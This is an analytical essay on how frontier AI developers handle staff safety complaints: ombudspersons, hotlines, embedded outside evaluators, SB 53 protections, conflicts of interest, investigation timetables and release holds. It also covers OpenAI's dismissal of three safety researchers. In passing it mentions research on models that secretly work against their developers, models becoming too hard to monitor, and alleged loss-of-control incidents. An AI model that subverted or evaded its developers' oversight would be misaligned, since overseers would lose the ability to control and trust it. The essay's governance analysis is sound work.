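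The confidentiality an organisational ombudsperson offers has weaker legal backing than staff may assume. In 1997 a federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege for what employees of McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft maker, had told its ombudsman. In a 1995 case about the California Institute of Technology, a California court was more willing to protect such conversations, but only under a qualified privilege, which a judge can set aside. In February 2026 the American Bar Association urged states to pass a model law on organisational ombuds, and any protection depends on what each state decides. The International Ombuds Association (2026) has since helped set up a task force to plan lobbying for the law.

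It is unclear whether any frontier developer had appointed an ombudsperson of either kind by late 2026. The complaint routes that Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly described go mainly through managers, compliance staff and executives, but a company could have an ombudsperson without announcing it.

### The "Right to Warn" process and the hotline

The idea of an independent recipient for AI complaints goes back at least to June 2024, when thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to create an anonymous process through which current and former staff could take concerns about risk to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also accepted that, once an adequate process existed, staff should use it before going public, a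 limit that appears in the Turkish translation in Yeni Akit's *OpenAI ve Google DeepMind'dan yapay zeka uyarısı! Açık mektup yayımladılar*.

The proposal would have stopped management from deciding who hears a complaint. Companies and legislators have since adopted parts of it. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI published its reporting policy in October 2024, a few months after a public row over non-disclosure agreements that appeared to make staff ask permission before approaching regulators. SB 53 then created the anonymous channel and the quarterly disclosures to directors. It also lets covered employees use the state's whistleblower hotline, according to the text at Counsel Stack.

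Companies have to take the Attorney General seriously as a recipient of complaints. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, called a loss of control in 80 incidents. But SB 53 includes nothing like the letter's independent organisation and doesn't clearly protect former staff.

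Kevin Frazier, a law professor, proposed a less formal option in *Why we need an AI safety hotline*, which MIT Technology Review published in September 2024. Employees with a bad feeling about a model but too little evidence for a report could talk it over with outside volunteers who know the field, then decide whether to go further. AIWI has since launched a similar service, Third Opinion, where insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without sharing confidential information.

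That condition limits how much the experts can help. If the engineer asks whether three more weeks of training could change the result of a biology test, a biologist will probably say that it depends on the details of the training, which are confidential. A hotline could still tell her that the question is serious, which may be all she needs before she files a report.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

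Evaluators who work inside a company can have the expertise and some of the access that a hotline lacks. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit them, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access". Their main job is to assess models and safeguards, but employees who work near them may well tell them about their concerns.

OpenAI announced its first four agreements on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, will send a team of six for four months. OpenAI selects the employees the team may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who approaches them but is not on the list, according to Boise State Public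 Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

For the engineer, this could be worse than using OpenAI's Integrity Line, where she can stay anonymous. The Apollo researcher would have to stop the conversation and go to OpenAI. He might try to withhold her name, but OpenAI could hardly approve a conversation with somebody it can't identify.

Apollo is also limited in how it can use what staff tell it. Under the terms thezvi quotes, it may not publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. There is a fair reason for the rule, since an evaluator who published rumours would sometimes be wrong, and an attestation puts OpenAI on record as confirming the claim. Two version numbers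 should be easy to establish from records, but Apollo's remit is covert subversion by models, so it has no obvious right to see the records of a biology test.

The other three assessors would be no easier to reach. Transluce, which is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, can talk only to researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. As thezvi points out, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is what a noncompliance complaint is about.

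Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that they have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they have learned informally. This helps evaluators who already know whom to ask, but it doesn't help an employee reach an evaluator without OpenAI finding out.

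OpenAI's staff also have a recent reason to be careful. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers it fired, had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI disputes the researchers' account and has said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

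Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it thinks Korbak did wrong, so his former colleagues can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, and many will probably tell evaluators less.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic's terms, announced on 15 October, are more generous. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can publish findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without its approval. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on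 alignment.

A noncompliance complaint therefore fits METR's remit at Anthropic. The researcher who thinks a Risk Report played down signs of evaluation awareness could tell the METR team, which should be able to look at the tests and publish its own view. It is less clear whether she could do so in private. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but it isn't known whether Anthropic agreed.

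METR may not see legally privileged information, either. If Anthropic's lawyers direct the investigation of her complaint, METR might be able to study the tests but not read the company's conclusions about them.

The engineer's complaint is a worse fit. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is the obvious outside expert on a biology test. But it is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. If the engineer told METR instead, its team might not be free to pass the concern on. The team works under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

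Evaluators at either company would also struggle to find time to handle complaints. During the Hugging Face investigation, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents and admitted that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'. Nobody has promised that an evaluator will log a complaint, reply to it or follow it up.

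Complaints could also become less private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the parties have discussed having company employees observe embedded teams at work to prevent leaks of trade secrets. An evaluator can't take a confidential complaint while a company employee is watching.

### Whether SB 53 protects staff who tell them

An employee who reports a concern to an independent party may get less legal protection than if she had told her boss. SB 53 protects an internal report only if the recipient has authority over her or is another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The law is new and there is little case law, so the answers below are interpretations of its text.

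| Recipient | Authority over the engineer? | Covered employee with power to investigate or correct? | Disclosure probably protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational ombudsperson | No | No, since the role excludes formal investigation | No |
| Investigating ombudsman on the payroll | No | Yes, if the job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes |
| Investigating ombudsman from an outside firm | No | No, not an employee | No |
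| Trustee of the LTBT | No, only a vote on who sits on the board | No, not an employee | No |
| Embedded evaluator | No | No, works for another organisation | No |

The engineer could argue that an organisational ombudsperson who makes informal inquiries has authority to "discover" the problem. But the ombudsperson would also have to be a covered employee, and it is hard to describe a neutral party who never determines facts as responsible for assessing catastrophic risk. An evaluator at Anthropic is employed by METR, though he may have a company laptop and a desk.

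Once a covered employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. If her disclosure falls outside the list because she told only the ombudsperson, she probably loses that advantage. She may also struggle to prove that she raised the problem, because the ombudsperson keeps no identifying records for the company and his professional standards require him to resist testifying.

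SB 53 also forbids policies and contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. Evaluators are not among the recipients the law lists, so OpenAI's restrictions on who may talk to Apollo don't seem to break this rule.

California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap. It too protects reports to a fellow employee with authority to investigate, so an engineer of any rank who reported a violation to an ombudsman employed by the company should be protected. It also bars employers from punishing an employee because they believe she may go to a government agency. A company could therefore still be liable if it fired an engineer for talking to METR because it feared she would call the Attorney General next.

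For now, the engineer is safest if she reports the mismatch in writing to her manager, or to a covered colleague who can investigate it, before she talks to an ombudsperson or evaluator. The ombudsperson should tell her this at their first meeting. A company could make this precaution unnecessary by promising in its employment contracts not to retaliate over disclosures to an ombudsperson or evaluator.

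An organisational ombudsperson can't be the recipient for SB 53's anonymous channel, because the association's standards bar him from taking formal notice. A developer that wants one independent recipient should employ an ombudsman with power to investigate, and let only the board set his pay or dismiss him. Being an employee makes him somewhat less independent, but the law would then protect most of the staff who report breaches to him, and the developer could more easily give him the logs. He could ask an embedded evaluator for a second opinion when everyone qualified inside the company had worked on the release.

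## When the person who receives complaints is implicated

Anyone who receives complaints, from a compliance lawyer to a board-appointed ombudsman, may receive one about themselves. A company can decide in advance who should take over when that happens, but it first has to define what counts as a conflict of interest. Most published rules cover only the obvious cases.

### Four degrees of conflict

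When the engineer reports the mismatched biology test, the recipient could have a conflict in any of these ways, from the most direct to the least:

- The recipient did it, for example by telling the testers to use the three-week-old version.
- The recipient approved it, by signing off the test plan or the release.
- The recipient works for someone who did it or approved it.
- The recipient had no part in it but would lose by the finding. A delayed release might cost them a bonus, some of the value of their shares, or a friendship.

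A stake in the outcome is the hardest of these to make rules about, because almost everybody has one at a company that pays staff partly in shares. Disqualifying them all would leave almost nobody to investigate. It makes more sense to have investigators declare their stakes and to exclude only those with an unusually large one, such as an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date.

The remedy depends on how the person is implicated. Someone who committed the act in question should not see the complaint until the investigator is ready to question them, since they could delete messages or work out who complained. Someone who approved the act usually knows about it already and may be a useful witness. An investigator who works for the accused may be honest but still has reason to fear them, so having the investigator answer to someone else for that case may be enough.

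Conflicts of interest are often not apparent at first. For example, an investigator can't tell from two version numbers who chose the older version. The case manager should therefore check for conflicts again whenever the investigator learns that someone else was involved.

### Where complaints about Anthropic's RSO go

In version 2.2 of its RSP, effective May 2025, Anthropic promised a way to escalate reports about the RSO's conduct to one or more board members. The reporting policy it published that December sent them to the company's president, as AIWI reported. The president, Daniela Amodei, is also a director, so reports sent to her still reach a member of the board. She apparently handled such complaints on the board's behalf even earlier, when Sam McCandlish was the RSO.

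Anthropic kept the promise in version 3.0 of the RSP, from February 2026, and made it slightly firmer by requiring that a director be one of the recipients, not just someone to whom a report can be escalated. But under the reporting policy it revised that same month, complaints about the RSO go to another senior leader, whose name Anthropic blacked out in the public copy. Unless that leader sits on the board or the policy also offers staff a director, it falls short of the RSP. Employees can presumably see the name, but outsiders can't check whether the leader is a director.

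So the revision probably didn't move these complaints from directors to executives, because they seem to have gone to somebody who is both. The bigger weakness is that Anthropic has never promised to send them to a director who is independent of management. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would satisfy the wording, even though he approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO. Anthropic could fix this by making that promise and publishing the director's job title.

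Version 3.0 did close a different gap. Under version 2.2, the RSO was responsible for telling the board about noncompliance that posed a material risk and for updating it on substantial cases and trends. An accused RSO could therefore have influenced how much the board heard about the accusation. Anthropic no longer assigns these duties to the RSO and promises the board quarterly updates on all reports. It doesn't specify who writes the updates, and it should rule out the RSO when a report is about the RSO.

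### What the other rules catch

OpenAI confirms that no conflict of interest exists before it assigns a misconduct case. This is broader than Anthropic's rule because it applies to any investigator, not just one officer. Its effectiveness depends on what OpenAI counts as a conflict and who checks for one. It also covers only misconduct, so experts who work for the head of safety could still review a safety concern about that person's decision.

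SB 53 has an exception for accused officers and directors, and Connecticut has a stricter ban on sharing a report with them. Both depend on whether the employee's report accuses them. If the engineer reports two version numbers and names nobody, the officer who chose the older version still gets the quarterly report.

| Rule | Did it | Approved it | Works for someone who did | Would lose by the finding |
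|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's rule on complaints about the RSO | Yes, but only for the RSO | Unclear, since an approval may not count as "conduct" | No | No |
| OpenAI's conflict check | Yes, in misconduct cases | Probably, in misconduct cases | Depends on OpenAI's idea of a conflict | Depends on OpenAI's idea of a conflict |
| SB 53's exception and Connecticut's ban | Yes, if the employee accuses an officer or director | Only if the employee calls the approval wrongdoing | No | No |
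| The EU directive's requirement of impartiality | Yes | Yes | Probably | Possibly |

The directive covers the most cases because it states a principle instead of a list, but someone still has to apply that principle to a colleague or a boss.

An employee who distrusts the RSO could abuse rules like these by accusing the RSO in every report just to get a different investigator. The company can limit this by asking for at least one fact that connects the accused with the event, and by letting someone above the accused decide whether they must step aside. The accused should keep their job in the meantime and have a chance to answer before anyone makes a finding.

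### Who should take over

The published rules cover hardly anyone above the RSO, so the arrangement below is a proposal. At each step, the investigator answers to someone the accused can't dismiss.

| Who the complaint accuses | Who appoints the investigator | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|
| The RSO | The head of compliance | The chair of the board's safety committee |
| The head of compliance | The chair of the audit committee | The audit committee |
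| The chief executive | A special committee of independent directors | That committee, then the board without the chief executive |
| The whole leadership, including directors | New directors who had no part in the events, or a public authority | Whoever appointed the investigator, with a public summary |

### A complaint against the RSO

Suppose the investigator finds a message in which the RSO told the testers not to bother testing the final version of the model. The head of compliance takes over the case from the RSO and appoints someone technical who doesn't work for the RSO. The findings bypass the chief executive because he shares responsibility for many of the RSO's decisions.

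A Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) accused in a complaint might still decide what the rules mean. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the RSO or the CEO resolved unintended ambiguities, and the RSO still makes judgement calls about what the policy means. If the RSO replies that the policy never required a test of the model's final version, the investigator may feel bound to accept that. For that complaint only, the board's safety committee should decide what the rule means.

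Somebody also has to approve Monday's release. If the RSO keeps that job during the investigation, they could approve the release that the complaint is about. The company should name a deputy in advance, preferably someone who doesn't report to the RSO.

### A complaint against the head of compliance

An employee might allege that the head of compliance closed three reports without reading them just before a release. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the compliance team sees reports from the anonymous channel first, so the head of compliance might read this allegation before anyone could redirect it. A check for conflicts of interest wouldn't help if the compliance team runs it.

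The reporting tool can prevent this by having employees indicate, before they write anything, whether the report concerns anyone in compliance, and by sending those reports straight to the chair of the audit committee. The chair also needs control of the message thread with an anonymous employee, because otherwise the accused person's staff would be asking that employee the follow-up questions.

The general counsel can take such a case only if the head of compliance doesn't report to them and the legal team had no part in closing the three reports. The audit committee's chair is a safer choice but has no staff, so the committee needs a budget for an outside investigator. Even then, the main witnesses will be people in the compliance team, giving evidence about a boss who may still be there afterwards.

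### A complaint against the chief executive

When a complaint is about the chief executive, every internal investigator has a conflict of interest, because everyone in management works for him. Only the board can act, and the chief executive usually sits on it. When OpenAI founded its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members were three outside directors and six employees, including Sam Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI creates committee to monitor safety of its artificial intelligence models* (2024). A safety complaint about Altman could have gone to a committee on which he sat. That September, OpenAI turned it into a committee of independent directors.

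The usual solution is a special committee, a small group of directors who handle a single matter because other directors have a conflict of interest. The board names the members and defines the question in a resolution. The committee hires its own law firm, which collects documents, interviews witnesses and reports back. The committee then decides what to do or recommends something to the full board.

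The wording of the resolution largely determines how independent the inquiry is. The committee needs the power to see any document, spend money without management's approval and widen the inquiry if the evidence raises other questions. If the committee can only recommend action, the accused should have no vote on the recommendation.

Delaware courts look closely at who sits on these committees. In the *Oracle* case (2003), shareholders accused directors of the software company of insider trading. Two Stanford professors who had joined the board after the trades investigated and cleared the accused in a report of more than 1,000 pages. The court refused to rely on it because one of the accused also taught at Stanford and others had close ties to the university as donors. Nobody had shown that the professors were dishonest, but to find wrongdoing they would have had to accuse a colleague and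 donors to their university. Investigators' independence would often be in question in AI too, because researchers, investors and directors tend to know each other.

Outside lawyers have limits too. Even a firm without the conflict that Enron's lawyers had in the Watkins case may hope for more work from the company. Lawyers also need technical help to judge a capability test, and attorney-client privilege lets the client keep the lawyers' findings private.

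### WilmerHale's review for OpenAI

OpenAI's board used this method after a dispute over the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

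A special committee of the new board, led by Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale in December. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete but published only a summary. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. In the summary, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Altman rejoined the board the same day. OpenAI also promised a whistleblower hotline and launched its Integrity Line the next month.

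The sharpest critics were Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had dismissed Altman. When OpenAI announced the result, they said they had told the investigators that deception and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. D'Cruze (2024) reports in *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members* that Toner later said in an interview that the board had not known about ChatGPT's launch until it was public, and that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said in the interview that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

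Board members replied that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". That is evidence about his behaviour after he returned, but it doesn't address claims about what he had told the previous board.

The summary and Toner's account could both be accurate. Directors may lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he tells them about safety, without being worried about any particular product. But readers of the summary can't tell whether that happened, because it doesn't list the statements the old board distrusted or establish which were false.

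Taylor and Summers joined the board after the events, so they had neither done nor approved anything under review. But they had a large stake in the outcome, because the staff had just shown that they might leave with Altman, and the company could have lost most of them if the committee had found against him. This doesn't mean the committee reached the wrong conclusion, but it was a good reason to publish more about the review.

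Enron's board did publish more, releasing a report of about 200 pages in February 2002. A special committee wrote it under William Powers, a law school dean who had joined the board to lead the inquiry. The report criticised executives, directors, the auditors and the company's lawyers. The committee's own lawyers were Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, one of the two firms that later merged to form WilmerHale, so such a firm can produce a detailed public report if its client wants one. But Enron was already bankrupt and had much less left to protect.

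### A complaint against the whole leadership

Suppose a researcher alleges that the chief executive, the RSO and all the directors knew that a Risk Report was misleading and let it be published. No current director could then credibly appoint an investigator, but the company could bring in new directors to form a special committee, as Enron did with Powers.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect such a director. But the trustees receive every Risk Report and must approve some of them, so they might be implicated as well. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appoints the company's directors. The two boards shared most of their members when OpenAI set up this structure in October 2025, so it is doubtful that the Foundation could judge those directors impartially.

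SB 53's reporting duty does not help when an employee accuses every officer and director. The exception then applies to all of them, and the company need not send the quarterly report to anyone.

An employee with a complaint this broad should go to the Attorney General, because the only people who can respond inside the company are the ones she has accused. The Attorney General can demand evidence without the company's permission, and SB 53 lists the Attorney General as a protected recipient. This is still the better route even though the office may take months to look at the case and may lack the expertise to judge it.

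### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what came before. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the leaker. Its security team called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The team suspected the three of passing secrets about model design to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired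 them.

OpenAI says its investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ republished, that the three researchers had violated its policies more than once. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. They said OpenAI is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes, but that this breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. They gave no details because, they said, the company generally keeps employment matters private.

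In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the article, which they say harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree not to build models that nobody can monitor. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed and discussed the work with directors and executives. Korbak says OpenAI was still writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says she asked the IT department to remove that access. She also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

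OpenAI says that using Signal broke its rules but was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak replies that disappearing messages are an ordinary security precaution in Silicon Valley. Both statements could be true, and the important question would then be whether OpenAI also fires employees who use Signal but don't criticise the company.

Wang's case is the most puzzling. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email, while the company told the Journal that it had no problem with the access itself. Perhaps it objected to something she did with the emails, but she says she shared nothing, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained the discrepancy between the two accounts.

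*OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, fairly points out that if OpenAI had fired the three researchers for their criticism, it would have strong reasons to deny it. The researchers also have reasons to describe their own conduct favorably. OpenAI's silence about the details may even protect them, if those details are worse than the public knows.

In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he shared a memo about weak security with members of the board. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he says the company told him the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. No independent body has published findings on his case either, so neither account lends much support to the other.

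### Who could examine a claim against safety leaders

OpenAI treats retaliation as misconduct, so it would normally investigate the researchers' claim itself. In 2024 it said that its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of possible violations. Security ran the investigation that led to the dismissals, and lawyers and HR staff usually take part in any dismissal. Compliance may be the only one of the four that took no part in the decision, and it would have to question a decision that the research leaders have publicly said they stand by.

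The researchers also wrote to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, which they count among the bodies responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI. The SAG is a poor choice to examine the dismissals because it is an internal group that advises management. In a post quoted by The Indian Express, Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Members of the SAG would be examining leaders they work for or alongside.

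The SSC is much better placed, since its members are independent directors with the power to stop a release. But OpenAI also made the committee responsible for approving the company's framework for model launches. If the researchers were right that newer models are becoming too hard to monitor, the committee may have approved rules that were too weak. Balesni also says he discussed his proposal for an industry agreement with a board member, who would therefore be a witness.

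METR, the evaluator Korbak worked with, can't judge the dispute either. OpenAI's objections include his communications with METR, and METR has since hired Greenblatt, who denies leaking anything to The Information.

It would help to separate the safety question from the employment question. The SSC can work with outside experts to examine whether new designs make models harder to monitor, regardless of what the researchers did with their phones. The board's Audit Committee is a better choice to investigate whether OpenAI punished three critics, because it can already receive serious misconduct allegations and does not approve the safety framework. The Audit Committee would need outside lawyers who had not advised on the dismissals, and any member who had discussed the disputed work with Balesni should step aside.

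Searching the phones also affects people who have nothing to do with the leak. A security team that reads a safety researcher's messages may find out who else has complained or is thinking of complaining. OpenAI could have someone outside the security team remove messages about complaints before the investigators see the rest.

None of the three bodies has publicly replied to the letter, and nobody has reported that any of them opened a review. Management answered instead, first in a memo that a research leader sent to staff on 7 October and then in the public statement two days later. In both, management agreed with the letter's recommendations and defended the dismissals.

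The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, protect open discussion and share the letter widely inside the company. They did not ask for an investigation, so the three bodies have not refused a request to look into the dismissals. The directors could look into them without being asked. They could ask the security team for its written findings, give the three researchers a chance to respond, and find out whether colleagues who used Signal in the same way still have their jobs.

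## Running and closing an investigation

An investigator without a conflict of interest still needs a procedure, and enough time to follow it before the model is released. Two voluntary guides from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover procedure for organisations of any kind, though neither is specific to AI. *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021) divides handling a report into four steps: receiving it, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. *Internal investigations of organizations* (ISO/TS 37008, 2023) covers the investigation itself.

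ISO 37002 defines an investigation as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for establishing facts and evaluating them objectively. Asking a colleague whether a missing test matters doesn't meet that definition. The process should determine whether wrongdoing has happened, is happening or is likely to happen, and ISO counts acts and omissions that put public safety at risk as wrongdoing. An investigator can therefore look into a warning about a release that is still two weeks away.

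### The steps in order

The table compares the final draft of ISO/TS 37008 with OpenAI's policy for misconduct cases.

| Step | ISO/TS 37008 | OpenAI's misconduct track |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Act promptly on every concern | Aims to reply within two business days |
| Check for conflicts | Keep the investigation free of conflicts of interest | Checks before assigning the case |
| Preserve records | Start locating evidence at once and have rules against deleting or altering it | Nothing specific |
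| Define the question | Set the scope and provide for changes to it | Whether someone broke a law or policy |
| Decide on interim measures | Be able to stop unlawful acts during the investigation | Nothing specific |
| Gather technical evidence | Collect documents and electronic data | Gathers documents |
| Interview | Prepare, conduct and record interviews | Interviews those involved |
| Find facts | Rely on factual evidence and document any limitations | Tries to determine whether there was a violation |
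| Choose a remedy | Keep it proportionate | Discusses findings with HR and others, then with the appropriate manager |
| Close | Write a report | Gives an update within 30 days and a notice once the issue is resolved |
| Follow up | Monitor the remedies and learn from the case | May check on the employee after 30 to 45 days, for certain concerns |

OpenAI presents its policy as a quick overview for staff, so its investigators may well do more than it describes. But an employee can't tell from the policy whether anyone will secure the evidence or pause a release, and OpenAI commits to even less on the safety track.

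Anthropic has settled who manages and who investigates a case, but its RSP does not promise the employee an answer.

### Before anyone asks a question

An acknowledgement should give the employee a case number, the case manager's name and the date of the next message. It should also include a question about when the decision she is worried about takes effect, because she may know the release date before Compliance does.

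The case manager should also tell the complainant how to hand over evidence. OpenAI's policy lists taking company documents outside its IT system as theft, unless the law protects doing so. An engineer who e-mails a test log to her home address for safekeeping could give the company a reason to discipline her. A secure upload link in the first message would avoid this.

The next steps are to check for conflicts of interest and preserve the records. ISO/TS 37008 advises investigators to identify where the evidence is from the beginning and to find out whether any important witness is about to leave the company. It also calls for rules against deleting, altering or hiding evidence, deliberately or accidentally.

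Accidental loss of evidence is a serious risk in AI cases. Teams routinely delete old checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights at one point in its training, because those of large models take up a lot of storage. Logging systems often erase their records after a fixed period. Evidence can therefore disappear within a month even if everyone acts honestly. OpenAI treats it as misconduct to discard records under a legal hold, which is an instruction to keep them, but this protects records only after someone has issued the hold.

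The wording of an instruction to keep records can reveal who complained. If Compliance orders the biology team to keep its logs for one test, the team will know what the complaint is about. It is safer for infrastructure staff to suspend deletion of everything connected with the release, preferably without telling the testers why.

The investigator should then write down the question before looking at the evidence. "Is the model safe?" is too broad to answer in two weeks. "Did the release have the usual approvals?" is easy to answer but may not address the complaint. A better question is "Did the team run the biology test that the framework requires on the version we plan to release, and if not, who decided that and why?" ISO/TS 37008 allows for the scope to change during an investigation. When the question changes, the file should record both versions and who approved the change.

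### A report on day 0 and a release on day 19

Suppose the engineer submits an anonymous report on Thursday 4 March 2027. She writes that the team skipped the required biology test on the final version of a model, and that she thinks the team lead dropped it to keep the launch date. The company plans to release the model on Tuesday 23 March. It has staff in California and the EU.

| Day | Date | What is due |
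|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thursday 4 March | The engineer reports |
| 4 | Monday 8 March | Acknowledgement under OpenAI's two-business-day target (misconduct only) |
| 7 | Thursday 11 March | Latest acknowledgement under the EU directive |
| 19 | Tuesday 23 March | Planned release |
| 30 | Saturday 3 April | Update under OpenAI's policy (misconduct only) |
| 31 | Sunday 4 April | First monthly update under SB 53 |
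| 99 | Friday 11 June | Latest feedback under the EU directive, if the company acknowledged the report on day 7 |

The only deadlines before the release are for acknowledging the report. A company could meet every deadline in the table, release the model on 23 March without the test, and tell the engineer in April that its investigation was still going on.

The deadlines are also less strict than they look. OpenAI only "aims" to meet its target for acknowledging a report, and extenuating circumstances can delay the 30-day update. If Compliance treats the skipped test as a safety concern, neither period applies. Under California's *§ 1107.1* (2025), a company may truthfully report in a monthly update that nobody has started investigating. AIWI points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit it to the monthly employee updates that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

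According to OpenAI's appendix for EU staff, the law may protect an employee who goes public after the company or an authority has failed to act appropriately by the EU's deadline. In this example, that protection could not apply until June.

The company therefore needs its own timetable, which it should work out backwards from the release date. This one would fit:

- Friday 5 March (day 1): Compliance acknowledges the report, suspends deletion and appoints an investigator from another testing team.
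- Monday 8 March (day 4): The investigator searches the logs and finds no biology test of the final version.
- Tuesday 9 March (day 5): The head of compliance orders a hold. The company may not release the model until it has passed the test.
- Wednesday 10 March (day 6): A second team starts the test, which takes six days. The investigator begins interviews.
- Wednesday 17 March (day 13): The investigator sends draft findings to a second technical reader and asks the engineer for comments.
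- Friday 19 March (day 15): The investigator signs the findings, and the board's safety committee receives them.
- Tuesday 23 March (day 19): The release goes ahead if the model has passed.

None of this delays the launch if the test goes well. But some tests, particularly those with human participants, take longer than six days, and then the release would have to wait.

### Who can order a hold

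A hold temporarily stops a decision, such as releasing a model, while someone finds out whether a complaint is right. It doesn't imply that anyone did anything wrong. Without a hold, the investigator has to persuade people to change their plans, and the company releases the model on schedule if they don't answer in time.

Both ISO guides support the idea. ISO 37002 includes "taking preliminary measures" in its definition of triage, the first sorting of a report, and suggests considering how likely and how severe the harm would be. ISO/TS 37008 asks organisations to have policies or processes for stopping unlawful actions immediately, even during an investigation. That advice fits the engineer's case, because releasing a model without a test that the company's framework requires would probably break SB 53. It fits a risk-judgement complaint less well, since a reckless release may be lawful.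 A company that wants holds in those cases has to provide for them itself.

Several people could order a hold:

| Who | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The investigator | Knows the evidence first | Might seem to have decided the case already |
| The head of compliance | Has the file and did not approve the release | May lack the technical knowledge or the standing to resist pressure |
| The RSO, or an equivalent executive | Understands the test and can withhold approval | May have approved the plan that left the test out |
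| The chief executive | Can stop anything in the company | Answers for the launch date and its revenue |
| The chair of the board's safety committee | Can overrule management | May take days to reach and depends on others for technical advice |

The head of compliance should probably have the power to order a short hold, perhaps five working days, after taking technical advice. Only the chair of the safety committee should be able to extend the hold or lift it early, though executives could argue their case to the chair. If the head of compliance is implicated, the chair should decide whether to order the hold.

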